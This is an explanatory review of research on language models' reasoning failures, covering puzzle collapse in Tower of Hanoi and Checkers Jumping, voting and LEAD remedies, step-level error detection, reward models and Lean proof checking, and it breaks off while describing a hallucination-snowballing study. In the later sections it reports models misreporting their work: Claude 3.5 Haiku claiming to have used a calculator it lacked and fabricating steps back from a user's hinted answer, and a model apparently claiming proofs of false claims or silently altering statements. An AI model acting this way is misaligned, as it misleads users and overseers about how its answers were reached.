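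### The accuracy collapse

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) gave Tower of Hanoi, Checkers Jumping and two other puzzles to reasoning models, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They ran each puzzle size 25 times per model, with a limit of 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked every move. It accepted solutions that were longer than necessary, but one illegal move failed the whole attempt.

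On the smallest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium ones, and on large ones the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at 7 or 8 disks. In Checkers Jumping, they failed at four checkers of each colour, which takes only 24 moves. Near the point of collapse, the models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left.

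The researchers then added an algorithm to the prompt, and accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle size as before. This surprised them because following a method should take less work than finding one. The Tower of Hanoi algorithm gave the full procedure for solving the puzzle, but the Checkers Jumping algorithm was a search that tries every possible move and backtracks from dead ends, so the model still had to find the solution. The Checkers result is therefore weak evidence about whether models can carry out known steps.

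Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds". The abrupt collapse is weak evidence for this, because each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the 8-disk puzzles and collapsed at 9 disks. An 8-disk puzzle takes 255 moves, so if the model made mistakes at a constant rate, it would have erred on about 0.67% of moves. At that rate, it would solve 43% of puzzles with 7 disks, 3% with 9 and 0.1% with 10.

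The team also noted that the first wrong move came early, typically around move 40 or 50 with 8 disks and around move 100 with 10. A constant error rate of 0.67% per move would have a similar effect, since half of all attempts would go wrong by about move 104.

One of their observations is harder to explain this way. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12. The shortest solution for 12 disks begins with the complete 10-disk solution, so a model that applied the method consistently would make the same first 1,023 moves in both cases. The number of disks therefore seems to have affected how the model worked from the start.

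### Replies to Apple

The best-known reply to Apple's paper is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), which the AI model Claude Opus mostly wrote. It argues that the models ran out of tokens. At about 10 tokens per move, listing the moves takes some 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13, which is over the limit. Failures with 13 or more disks are therefore not evidence of invalid reasoning, and Apple's team removed them from a revised version of the paper.

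But the moves for 8 disks need only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse comes well before the token limit and suggests that models cut their answers short. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early can explain an incomplete list, but not an illegal move near the beginning.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested whether output limits explain the failures on Tower of Hanoi by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting from the current position. In ten attempts at each size, the model still struggled from about 8 disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they had trouble with as few as 4 disks. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without finishing. Output limits therefore do not account for the failures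 at 8 to 12 disks.

Lawsen correctly objected that the original study counted unsolvable cases of River Crossing, another of Apple's puzzles, as failures. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. Six or more pairs cannot cross if the boat holds three people. Apple's team dropped these cases and argued that the models already failed with three pairs, which takes 11 crossings.

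Gemini 2.5 Pro had little difficulty with three pairs in the test by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, so not all reasoning models share that failure. It also solved the puzzle for 100 pairs when the boat held four people. With a boat that size, one pair can stay aboard and ferry the others across one pair at a time, which takes 197 crossings. The model did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three. Those solutions are far shorter, but few sequences of moves are safe.

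Lawsen also asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. Most of the programs were correct and took fewer than 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for reliable statistics. Shojaee and colleagues replied that such programs are probably in the training data, and that they wanted to test whether models can carry out the steps themselves. A model that can write the program already has the method, from understanding or from memory, which helps explain why adding the algorithm to the prompt did not help. The correct programs therefore suggest that the models fail at carrying out the moves rather than at finding the method, but writing a program does not show that a model can carry out the moves itself.

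Random token sampling was not the main cause of the mistakes. When Apple's team ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, which removes the randomness, it collapsed slightly earlier, at 8 disks.

### Small errors that accumulate

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, kept the number of disks at 10 and varied how many moves they asked for. They shuffled the disks' labels so that a model could not recite a memorised solution. They also supplied a simple rule for choosing which disk to move, based on the position of the last 1 in the move's binary number, counted from the right. Move 4, for example, is 100 in binary, so the third-smallest disk moves. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 still became less accurate as the list of moves got longer.

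Raju and Netrapalli propose that the network's attention operation is slightly inaccurate. The small errors add up over the text, and the model writes a wrong token when their sum crosses a threshold. This leads to a formula for accuracy with two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which an error can plausibly go. For q = 2, it simplifies to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(r·c²))

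where c is the length of the task. The table compares this with a constant error rate, using an invented noise rate of 0.0001 and a constant rate chosen to give the same accuracy at 100 moves.

| Moves | Accumulating errors | Constant error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 400 | 6% | 16% |

When errors accumulate, accuracy stays high for longer and then drops more steeply. The formula fits the Tower of Hanoi results well, and the researchers report that assuming independent errors at a fixed rate per token fits their data poorly. They conclude that the collapse comes from accumulated noise rather than a failure of reasoning. Other causes could produce a similar curve, so the good fit does not establish the mechanism. The formula also failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, possibly because the model used different methods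 for numbers of different lengths.

Raju and Netrapalli disagree with Apple partly about what "reasoning" means. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple count carrying out a long series of logical steps as reasoning, while Raju and Netrapalli hold that a model can fail to carry out the steps even when its reasoning is intact.

### A million moves without an error

If small errors accumulate in a long text, one remedy is to give the model a fresh start at every move. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this for 20 disks. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without reasoning training. Each call contained only the rules, the previous move, the current position and this procedure:

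- If the previous move did not move the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg clockwise.
- Otherwise, make the only legal move that does not involve the smallest disk.

In each call, GPT-4.1-mini returned one move and the resulting position, which a program passed to the next call. The model never saw its earlier reasoning, so it had little opportunity for self-conditioning. In trials, the error rate per move stayed about the same as the researchers added disks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, struggled even when it had to give only a few moves at a time. One likely reason for the difference is that GPT-4.1-mini received a rule that determines the next move, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had to work out what to do next from a position in the middle of the puzzle.

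Even at 99.9% accuracy per move, the chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right is less than 1 in 10⁴⁵⁵. Meyerson and colleagues therefore asked the model for each move repeatedly until one answer had three more votes than any other.

To see how much this helps, suppose that each vote is correct with probability p and that all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. Voting stops when one answer leads by k. If the correct answer wins after w wrong votes, it has received w + k votes, and any particular order of these votes has probability

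pʷ⁺ᵏ · (1 − p)ʷ

Now replace every correct vote in that sequence with a wrong one and every wrong vote with a correct one. The wrong answer then wins, and the probability is

(1 − p)ʷ⁺ᵏ · pʷ

The first probability is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times the second, whatever w is. Every winning sequence for the correct answer has a mirror image of this kind, so the same ratio holds for the total chances of the two answers. These chances add up to 1, which gives

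P(correct answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, voting picks the wrong move about once in a billion times. If the errors are independent, the chance of a perfect run is this formula raised to the power of the number of moves:

| Lead required | Perfect run at 99.9% per vote | Perfect run at 99% per vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 35% | practically 0 |
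| 3 | 99.9% | 34% |
| 4 | 99.9999% | 98.9% |

Each vote added to the required lead divides the error rate by about 1,000 in the first case and 100 in the second. The required lead therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. In the actual run, the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

Voting works best on single moves. If each call had to produce a long series of moves, few complete answers would be correct, and the system would need far more calls to find one that won by three votes.

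### Votes that fail together

The calculation depends on separate answers to the same question failing independently. Meyerson and colleagues first tested this by running GPT-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 moves, and it never got the same move wrong both times. However, at an error rate near 1 in 1,000, repeated errors on the same move would be rare even if some moves were moderately harder than others.

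If errors were independent, the first two votes in the full run should both have been wrong on at most one or two moves. The researchers found more such moves, especially when their program tried to repair badly formatted answers. They reduced the number by discarding every answer in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens. Answers over about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, often because the model had made an early mistake and was going in circles. In one such answer, the model overlooked that the smallest disk was on top of disk 2. It therefore found three legal moves when the procedure should have left only one, and spent the rest of its 2,048 tokens trying to explain the discrepancy.

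The hardest move, number 10,241, needed 18 votes. The position was as follows, with the disks on each peg listed from bottom to top:

- Peg 0: 20, 19, 18, 17, 16, 15, 12, 1
- Peg 1: 13
- Peg 2: 14, 11, 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2

The smallest disk had just moved, so the only legal move was to put disk 2 on disk 13. In some answers, the model mistook disk 14 for the top disk on peg 2 and moved disk 13 onto it. One of these answers had correctly read the last number on peg 0 as the top disk, but then used the first number for peg 2. The misreading is a context inconsistency, and the choice of move follows validly from it.

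The wrong answers also gave different resulting positions, with some listing disk 13 at the bottom of peg 2 and others at the top. The system compared positions as well as moves, so it counted these as different answers and split the votes for the wrong move. If the positions had matched, those votes would have been counted together against the correct move.

### Where voting fails

By the same formula, voting can also lower accuracy. If the model is right only 40% of the time and its wrong answers agree, requiring a lead of three votes gives the correct answer a 23% chance of winning. Requiring a lead of ten reduces this to less than 2%.

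Pushkin and Abbé found steps of this kind in Checkers Jumping. They gave models a strategy that determines a correct move in every position, and asked for one move and the resulting row at a time. They then repeated each step 25 or 50 times to estimate its error rate. In the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any move, with up to 12 disks. In Checkers Jumping, most steps had almost no errors, but a few failed more than half the time. This happened to o4-mini with 12 or more checkers of each colour and to GPT-5.2 with 15. (Both models ran at low reasoning effort.)

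The hard steps differed between models, so the puzzle's difficulty alone does not explain them. o4-mini failed mainly because of copying errors. It usually chose the right move but wrote down the resulting row incorrectly, often leaving out a red checker when one joined a long red block. GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue checker to a long block. Transformers are known to have trouble copying long runs of the same symbol. Such runs do not occur in the Tower of Hanoi, where every disk has its own number. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers too, but have not tested this.

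A simple length check would also catch these mistakes, because a missing or extra checker changes the length of the row. Meyerson and colleagues discarded answers with a program that included a similar test, which rejected any position that did not contain each of the 20 disks exactly once. Pushkin and Abbé compared their method with voting that used no such filter. Their results therefore show that voting cannot correct a consistent mistake, but they do not rule out that an outside program could have detected it.

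### Looking several moves ahead

Pushkin and Abbé's own remedy, LEAD, gives the model a little more context at the difficult points. For each step it works as follows:

1. The system asks for the next move several times, usually as many times as there are checkers of each colour. If all the answers agree, it accepts the move.
2. If they disagree, it asks the model for the next eight moves, once from the current position and once from the position before it.
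3. It discards any series from the earlier position that does not begin with the move already made, and asks again.
4. It takes the prediction for the current step from each remaining series as a vote, and continues until one answer leads by three.

GPT-5.2's hardest step with 15 checkers of each colour shows why this helps. The model got that step right 50% of the time when it started there, 74% when it started one move earlier, and 100% when it started two moves earlier. The position at that step is the same in each case, but with an earlier start the model reaches it partway through its answer. Correct moves earlier in the answer also seem to make later ones more reliable, which is the favourable counterpart of self-conditioning.

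The table shows how often each method solved the whole puzzle.

| Model | Checkers of each colour | Moves | One answer per move | Voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
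| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3-235B | 14 | 224 | 0% | 100% | 84% |
| Qwen3-235B | 15 | 255 | 0% | 94% | 96% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16 | 288 | 0% | 0% | 60% |

LEAD did better than voting in most cases, though not for Qwen3-235B with 14 checkers of each colour. It can also fail at the first stage if every answer contains the same mistake. This would have happened so often on the largest puzzles given to GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-235B that the researchers increased the number of first-stage answers to 70.

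Parts of LEAD were removed one at a time to find out which mattered most. With 13 checkers of each colour, o4-mini's success rate fell from 76% to 52% when the system kept series of moves that contradicted earlier moves, to 28% when it asked for no moves beyond the current step, and to 0% without the votes from the earlier position. Starting from a different position therefore contributed most, and looking ahead from the hard position alone was not enough. At this size, o4-mini used about 7 million tokens per puzzle with LEAD, compared with 1.5 million for voting alone.

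### Length and difficulty

With voting, GPT-5.2 solved every Checkers Jumping puzzle of 224 moves, none of 255 moves and 96% of those with 288 moves. No formula based only on the number of moves could predict this. The number of steps predicts failure well when all the steps are about equally hard, as in the Tower of Hanoi with one call per move. In Checkers Jumping, success depends on whether the puzzle contains a step that the model usually gets wrong, because a single such step can make voting fail however reliable the others are.

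The same distinction matters for tests of newer models. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2, on nine puzzles, including Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping. The models did well on small puzzles, but accuracy dropped sharply beyond a certain size, often by more than 50%. Neither this study nor Pushkin and Abbé's includes models from the second half of 2026.

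Utsho and colleagues reasoned that a model that follows an algorithm should get worse gradually, while one that relies on learned patterns should fail abruptly. They concluded that the models rely on brittle rules of thumb. Their own formula undermines this test for the Tower of Hanoi. It gives the chance of solving a puzzle with n disks as p raised to the power 2ⁿ − 1, where p is the accuracy per move. A model that applied the right algorithm with 99.9% accuracy per move would therefore solve 77% of puzzles with 8 disks, 36% with 10 and 2% with 12.

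## Locating the first wrong step in written solutions

A simulator can check every move of the Tower of Hanoi because the puzzle has only a few rules. Ordinary written solutions mix algebra with English and skip some steps, so researchers usually ask people to find where they go wrong.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people label solutions to competition problems, written by a model based on GPT-4. One problem leads to the equation x/(3x − 7) = 2/5. The model rewrites this as 5x = 2(3x − 7) and then as 5x = 6x − 14. Each line gets one of three labels:

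- positive, if it is correct and reasonable;
- negative, if it is incorrect or unreasonable;
- neutral, if the case is unclear, for example because the line is valid but misleading or unhelpful.

A next line of x = 14 would count as positive, and x = 7 would count as negative. Many of the wrong branches in PrOntoQA would probably count as neutral.

The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Lightman and colleagues used the labels only up to the first mistake in each solution. They also chose solutions that reached a wrong answer but that their best checking model rated highly, because labels on obvious mistakes would have improved it less. This selection makes PRM800K useful for training but unsuitable for estimating how often a model makes mistakes.

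In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked experts with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics to find only the earliest wrong step in a solution, or to report that there was none. The 3,400 solutions came from twelve Qwen and Llama models. Three experts read each solution alongside a reference solution. If they disagreed, up to two more experts read it, until three agreed. The researchers discarded the solutions on which three experts never agreed, about 30% of the total.

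In one problem, a model must find a whole number n from 0 to 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. It correctly subtracts 360° to get cos 208°. It then applies the rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ) and gets cos(−28°). The experts marked this step as wrong because the right-hand side of the rule should have a minus sign. The next step, cos(−28°) = cos 28°, is true, but it leads to n = 28 when the answer is 152. Zheng and colleagues left such later steps unlabelled because it is debatable whether correct algebra on a wrong value counts as correct.

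### Right answers with a wrong step

The experts also read solutions that had reached the right answer, and many of these contained a mistake.

| Source of the problems | Right answers checked | With a wrong step | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH (competitions) | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiads) | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

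On the hardest set, grading by final answer alone would therefore have accepted more faulty solutions than sound ones. Some of the faults are missing justifications, which the experts counted as errors if they affected the solution's validity. The first three experts agreed on only 47.8% of the faulty Omni-MATH solutions that the researchers kept, compared with 80.1% of the sound ones. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

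A large share of first errors fell in the first four steps in GSM8K and MATH, and between the second and sixth steps in the two olympiad sets.

### From position to error rate

Early first errors do not mean that early steps are the riskiest, because fewer solutions reach the later steps without a mistake. The error rate at each step has to allow for this, as in the following invented set of 100 solutions of different lengths:

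| Step | Reached without a mistake | First errors here | Finished correctly here | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 15 | 10% |
| 2 | 75 | 9 | 16 | 12% |
| 3 | 50 | 7 | 18 | 14% |
| 4 | 25 | 4 | 11 | 16% |
| 5 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 20% |

The number of first errors falls from step to step, and 26 of the 32 occur in the first three steps. But the risk of a first error per attempt doubles between the first step and the fifth. Across all steps, there are 32 first errors in 260 attempts, a rate of 12.3%.

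The same calculation on ProcessBench would not give a natural error rate either. Zheng and colleagues chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers, so the share of faulty solutions is higher or lower than in the models' ordinary output, depending on the model and the problem.

### Grading answers and steps separately

In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) measured the gap between right answers and sound solutions on IneqMath, a test of 200 new olympiad-level problems. Each problem asks for a number or a relation. A simple example is to find the largest C for which a + b ≥ C√(ab) holds for all positive a and b. A model could try a = b = 1, find that C cannot exceed 2, and answer 2. The answer is correct, but testing one case doesn't prove that the inequality holds for all positive a and b.

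One language model checked the final answer, and four others each looked for one kind of fault. A solution had to pass all five checks.

| Model | Right answer | Right answer and sound steps |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% |
| o4-mini | 65.0% | 15.5% |
| o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% |
| o3 | 37.0% | 21.0% |
| GPT-4o | 37.5% | 3.0% |

Averaged over the models, 85.0% of solutions had a logical gap, 59.7% generalised from particular examples, and 26.9% used rounded numbers where the proof needed exact ones. Only 6.8% contained a miscalculation, so a calculator would have helped little.

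These figures probably overstate how often the models made invalid inferences. A logical gap can be a true step that the model did not justify. The checkers also made mistakes, and the one for calculations agreed with human labels only 71% of the time. The standard limit of 10,000 tokens lowered some models' scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 6.0% under that limit but 43% on a sample of 40 problems in a later experiment. However, o1 stayed at 8.0% even with up to 40,000 tokens.

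Scores on written proofs have since risen sharply. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 earned 98.2% of the points on the six proof problems of the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, with human reviewers checking the grades. A year earlier, the best model had scored just under 5% on the 2025 olympiad. Among other 2026 models, GPT-5.4 scored 95.2%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 74.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 47.0%.

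Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to the *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026). The grading was stricter than at the contest, because a complete proof earned 7 points and a solution with any essential step unproved earned none. The weaker models in the same test failed Problem 3 in all eighteen runs that used coding agents.

In BrokenArXiv, another of Dekoninck and colleagues' tests, models must try to prove claims that recent research has shown to be false. Any supposed proof must contain at least one invalid step, so the grader doesn't have to find it. GPT-6 Astra did not claim a proof in any of its 168 responses to the August 2026 questions. It called the claim false in 77 and said it could not prove it in the other 91. Gemini 4 Argon scored only 39.8% on the October questions, below the 66.7% that a model would have scored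 by always declining, so it must often have claimed a proof or changed the statement without saying so.

### Models that score each step

Lightman and colleagues collected their labels to train a *process reward model*, a language model that estimates, after the last token of each step in a solution, the probability that the step is correct. The score for the whole solution is the product of these probabilities. Ten steps at 0.99 give about 0.90, but if one of them drops to 0.2, the score falls to 0.18. Length also lowers the product, so fifty steps at 0.99 give only 0.61.

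The usual alternative to a process reward model is an outcome reward model, which learns from right and wrong final answers. Its training therefore counts a faulty solution as right if it happens to end correctly. Lightman and colleagues had each model pick the best of 100 solutions to each of 234 recent exam questions in mathematics and science. The process model's choices were right 72.9% of the time and the outcome model's 63.8%. Taking the most common answer gave 61.3%. The two models had learned from different solutions, but process labels also gave better results in a smaller experiment that used the same solutions for both.

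Human labels for individual steps are expensive, so a system called Math-Shepherd instead rates a step by how often a model that continues from it reaches the right answer. Zheng and colleagues found that process reward models trained this way were poor at locating errors, and suggested that right answers reached through wrong steps had corrupted the labels.

Li and colleagues made their labels for FG-PRM by planting errors in correct solutions. They planted all six types in their classification, from logical inconsistency to fabrication. The process has three stages:

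1. Llama-3-70B decides whether a step is suitable for a given type of error. A step that contains only arithmetic, for instance, is a poor place for a factual error.
2. The same model reads the correct solution up to that point and writes a faulty next step, guided by instructions and two examples.
3. The researchers train six reward models on the results, one for each type, and combine their scores.

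When FG-PRM chose among 64 solutions to each MATH problem, its choice was correct 57% of the time, compared with 53% for an ordinary process reward model and 48% for taking the most common answer. The researchers sampled only 100 test problems, so the four-point lead may amount to four problems. Finding and naming the errors was harder. On planted logical inconsistencies, FG-PRM scored 0.549 and the ordinary model 0.455, on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. Prompted general models did better on factual errors and fabrications, probably because they contain more factual knowledge.

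### Finding mistakes in their own and others' work

A general language model can also look for errors without special training when prompted to do so. The ProcessBench scores in the table combine accuracy on faulty and on sound solutions, so a model cannot score well by reporting an error in every solution.

| Model | Year of test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd reward model | 2024 | 31.5 |
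| Reward model trained on PRM800K | 2024 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview (reasoning) | 2024 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 2024 | 87.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | 79.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2026 | 84.7 |

Reasoning models made the largest difference. QwQ-32B-Preview found the faulty cosine identity by testing it at 30°, where the two sides had opposite signs. The 2026 scores, reported in *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues), are no higher than o1-mini's, but they come from a different prompt. Zheng and colleagues also acknowledge that some of their labels may be wrong, so the test may have little room left to show improvement.

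Models face a separate problem when correcting their own work, because they may judge a mistake by the same faulty reasoning that produced it. Zheng and colleagues cite *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Jie Huang and others, 2023) as evidence that general models struggle to find and fix their errors without outside feedback. Sheng and colleagues had models criticise and revise their own inequality solutions once. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 43% to 48%, a gain of only two problems out of 40.

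Later systems build checking into the whole process. Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent based on a reasoning model, writes a proof in ordinary language, checks it and revises it. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), it solved four open Erdős problems without human help in a study of 700. Self-checking can therefore be part of a system that works, but this result does not show how much of the success came from checking rather than from a better first draft.

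Dekoninck and colleagues compared three models as graders of the 2026 USA olympiad proofs. The table gives the total score that each grader awarded.

| Author of the proofs | Grade after human review | GPT-5.4 as grader | Gemini 3.1 Pro as grader | Claude Opus 4.6 as grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 95.8% | 95.2% | 95.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 74.4% | 85.7% | 80.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 47.0% | 66.1% | 58.9% |

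Gemini and Claude both gave their own proofs too many points, but Gemini overrated Claude's proofs by even more than its own, so bias toward their own proofs does not fully explain the errors. GPT-5.4's grades matched the human grades almost exactly. However, the human grades are not fully independent, because the reviewers could read the graders' comments and, for two geometry problems, assumed that the graders had found every relevant fault.

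Other comparisons with experts are less favourable to model graders. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 48 solutions to the 2025 USA olympiad and had 20 models grade them. Two human experts agreed with each other more closely than any model agreed with them. At the 2026 IMO, the official graders gave Nvidia's Nemotron system 30 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that model graders had also credited the system's proofs for Problems 3 and 6, which the official graders gave one point each.

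Models can also find errors in human work. An AI-assisted review of FrontierMath, a set of 350 research-level problems, flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. The human review that followed, cited in *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), found errors in 42%.

### Longer records

A mathematical solution in ProcessBench usually has fewer than ten steps. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested error finding on records of AI agents that search the web, run commands and talk to customers. Human experts labelled 8,509 steps in 1,000 records as helpful, neutral or harmful. They also labelled every later step that depended on a mistake as harmful until the agent corrected it, so the original error and the errors that follow from it get the same label.

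The best of 20 models, Gemini 3 Flash Preview with reasoning switched on, labeled 81.6% of steps correctly, but it identified the first error, or correctly reported that there was none, in only 65.8% of records. Once an agent has made an error, many later steps look wrong too, and noticing this is easier than finding the cause.

The next table shows accuracy on the first error in each of the four groups of tasks. The average lengths are approximate.

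| Tasks | Steps per record | Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | Qwen3-4B, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (linked facts) | 4 | 70.4% | 59.2% |
| GAIA (web research) | 7 | 65.2% | 29.2% |
| BFCL (using software tools) | 10 | 64.0% | 29.2% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 14 | 63.6% | 38.0% |

Gemini's accuracy falls slightly as the records get longer. Qwen3-4B's accuracy halves between the first two length groups but recovers on the longest records, so length cannot be the only cause. The tasks also differ in difficulty and in where errors occur. In HotpotQA and GAIA, many first errors occur at the first step, often because of a badly formed command, while in τ²-Bench they tend to occur later. To isolate the effect of length, researchers would need to vary it within one kind of task.

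Reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy at locating the first error from 40.7% to 46.0%, but GPT-5.2 scored 58.3% without it and 57.5% with it.

The records also show that the share of correct steps can be misleading. Of the five agents whose work the experts labelled, Qwen3-4B-Instruct completed the fewest tasks, yet a relatively high share of its steps were correct. It tended to give up early on hard tasks, before it could make more mistakes.

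### Proof checkers

In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes the statement and the proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks every inference against fixed rules, so nobody has to judge whether a step follows. An author can get around the check, for example by marking a gap with the word "sorry" or adding an axiom that asserts what is missing, but another program can search for these shortcuts. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) describes such a search for nine conjectures that an AI model solved and four further problems. It found no shortcuts in the thirteen files, which contain about 13,000 lines.

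Formal proofs are more work to write. In September 2026, Dekoninck and colleagues asked models to prove 53 recent research results in Lean, choosing results for which a formal proof seemed feasible. Claude Opus 5.5 proved 47.2% and GPT-6.1 Sol 35.8%.

In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a much larger formal proof in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*. It is a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, wrote the formal proof in 24 days. The work also exposed mostly minor errors in the published arguments.

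If Lean accepts a proof, every step is valid, but Lean can also reject a proof whose mathematics is correct. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude models write each step of a proof twice, once in English and once in Lean, and used Lean's output to label the English version. Claude Opus 5 then reviewed 47 proofs labelled as faulty and found no mathematical error in 20 of them. Often the idea was sound but the Lean command was wrong, for example because it applied an equation in the wrong direction. The researchers removed the categories of error where these false alarms were most common, though some probably remain. When they tested four leading models on 200 of the labelled proofs, all four disagreed with the labels on the same 26, and some of those labels may be wrong.

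Lean also cannot check whether the formal statement matches the question. Suppose someone translates 2x + 3 = 11 into Lean but types 9 instead of 11. Lean will accept a valid proof that x = 3, but the answer to the original question is x = 4. The error is a context inconsistency in the translation. A missing condition or a slightly unusual definition can cause subtler mismatches.

A person or a model therefore has to compare the formal statement with the original. Dekoninck and colleagues use a person experienced in Lean. *Magenta* (2026) describes a system in which a language model reads the problem, the informal solution and the Lean proof, and rejects the result if they differ in substance. That model can also misread a statement, and Lean cannot check its verdict.

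## Written steps that did not produce the answer

Lean or a careful reader can check whether a written step follows from the ones before it, but not whether the step helped to produce the answer, which is the other sense of "faithful". Working can fail in both senses when the answer is fixed before the model writes the working. If that answer is wrong, any working that ends in it must contain a false statement or an invalid step, because valid steps from true statements never lead to a false one.

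### Three calculations in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Claude 3.5 Haiku described its addition of 36 and 59 only after answering. Lindsey and colleagues also traced the model while it wrote out its steps.

One problem required the square root of 0.64. The map of the network showed that the model computed the square root of 64, which is 8, and used this to get 0.8. The written step matched this calculation.

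Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model cannot work out directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none, and gave a value. The researchers found no evidence of a calculation and concluded that the model was probably guessing. Anthropic calls this "bullshitting", a term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt for making claims without caring whether they are true. The researchers' map of the model's computation is incomplete, so they may have missed some calculation. For instance, the model could have favoured certain digits, because the cosine of a random number is most likely to be close to 1 or −1.

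In a third case, the model had to find the same cosine and multiply it by 5, and the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model gave the cosine as 0.8, which it had computed internally by dividing the user's 4 by 5. (The cosine is actually about 0.76 if the angle is in radians and 0.92 if it is in degrees.) The multiplication, 0.8 × 5 = 4, is correct. The only error is the value of the cosine, and the written steps do not show how the model got it.

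Lindsey and colleagues tested this explanation in the original model. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for division by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. When they changed the number in the hint, the working consistently ended at the new number. Hints did not have this effect on the square-root problem, where the model always found that the square root of 64 is 8, despite some second-guessing.

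The experiment shows that a model can work backwards from a hint, but not how often it does. The researchers chose somewhat artificial problems and had a clear idea of what they might find. Their method also does not show why the model used the hint.

### Committing to an answer in the first word

A model can also commit itself to a wrong answer without a hint. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions on three topics, with 500 questions on each:

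- Prime numbers: whether a given number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime. The right answer was always yes.
- Senators: whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college. The right answer was always no.
- Flights: whether a traveller could get from one city to another, given a list of 12 one-way flights among 14 cities. The right answer was always no.

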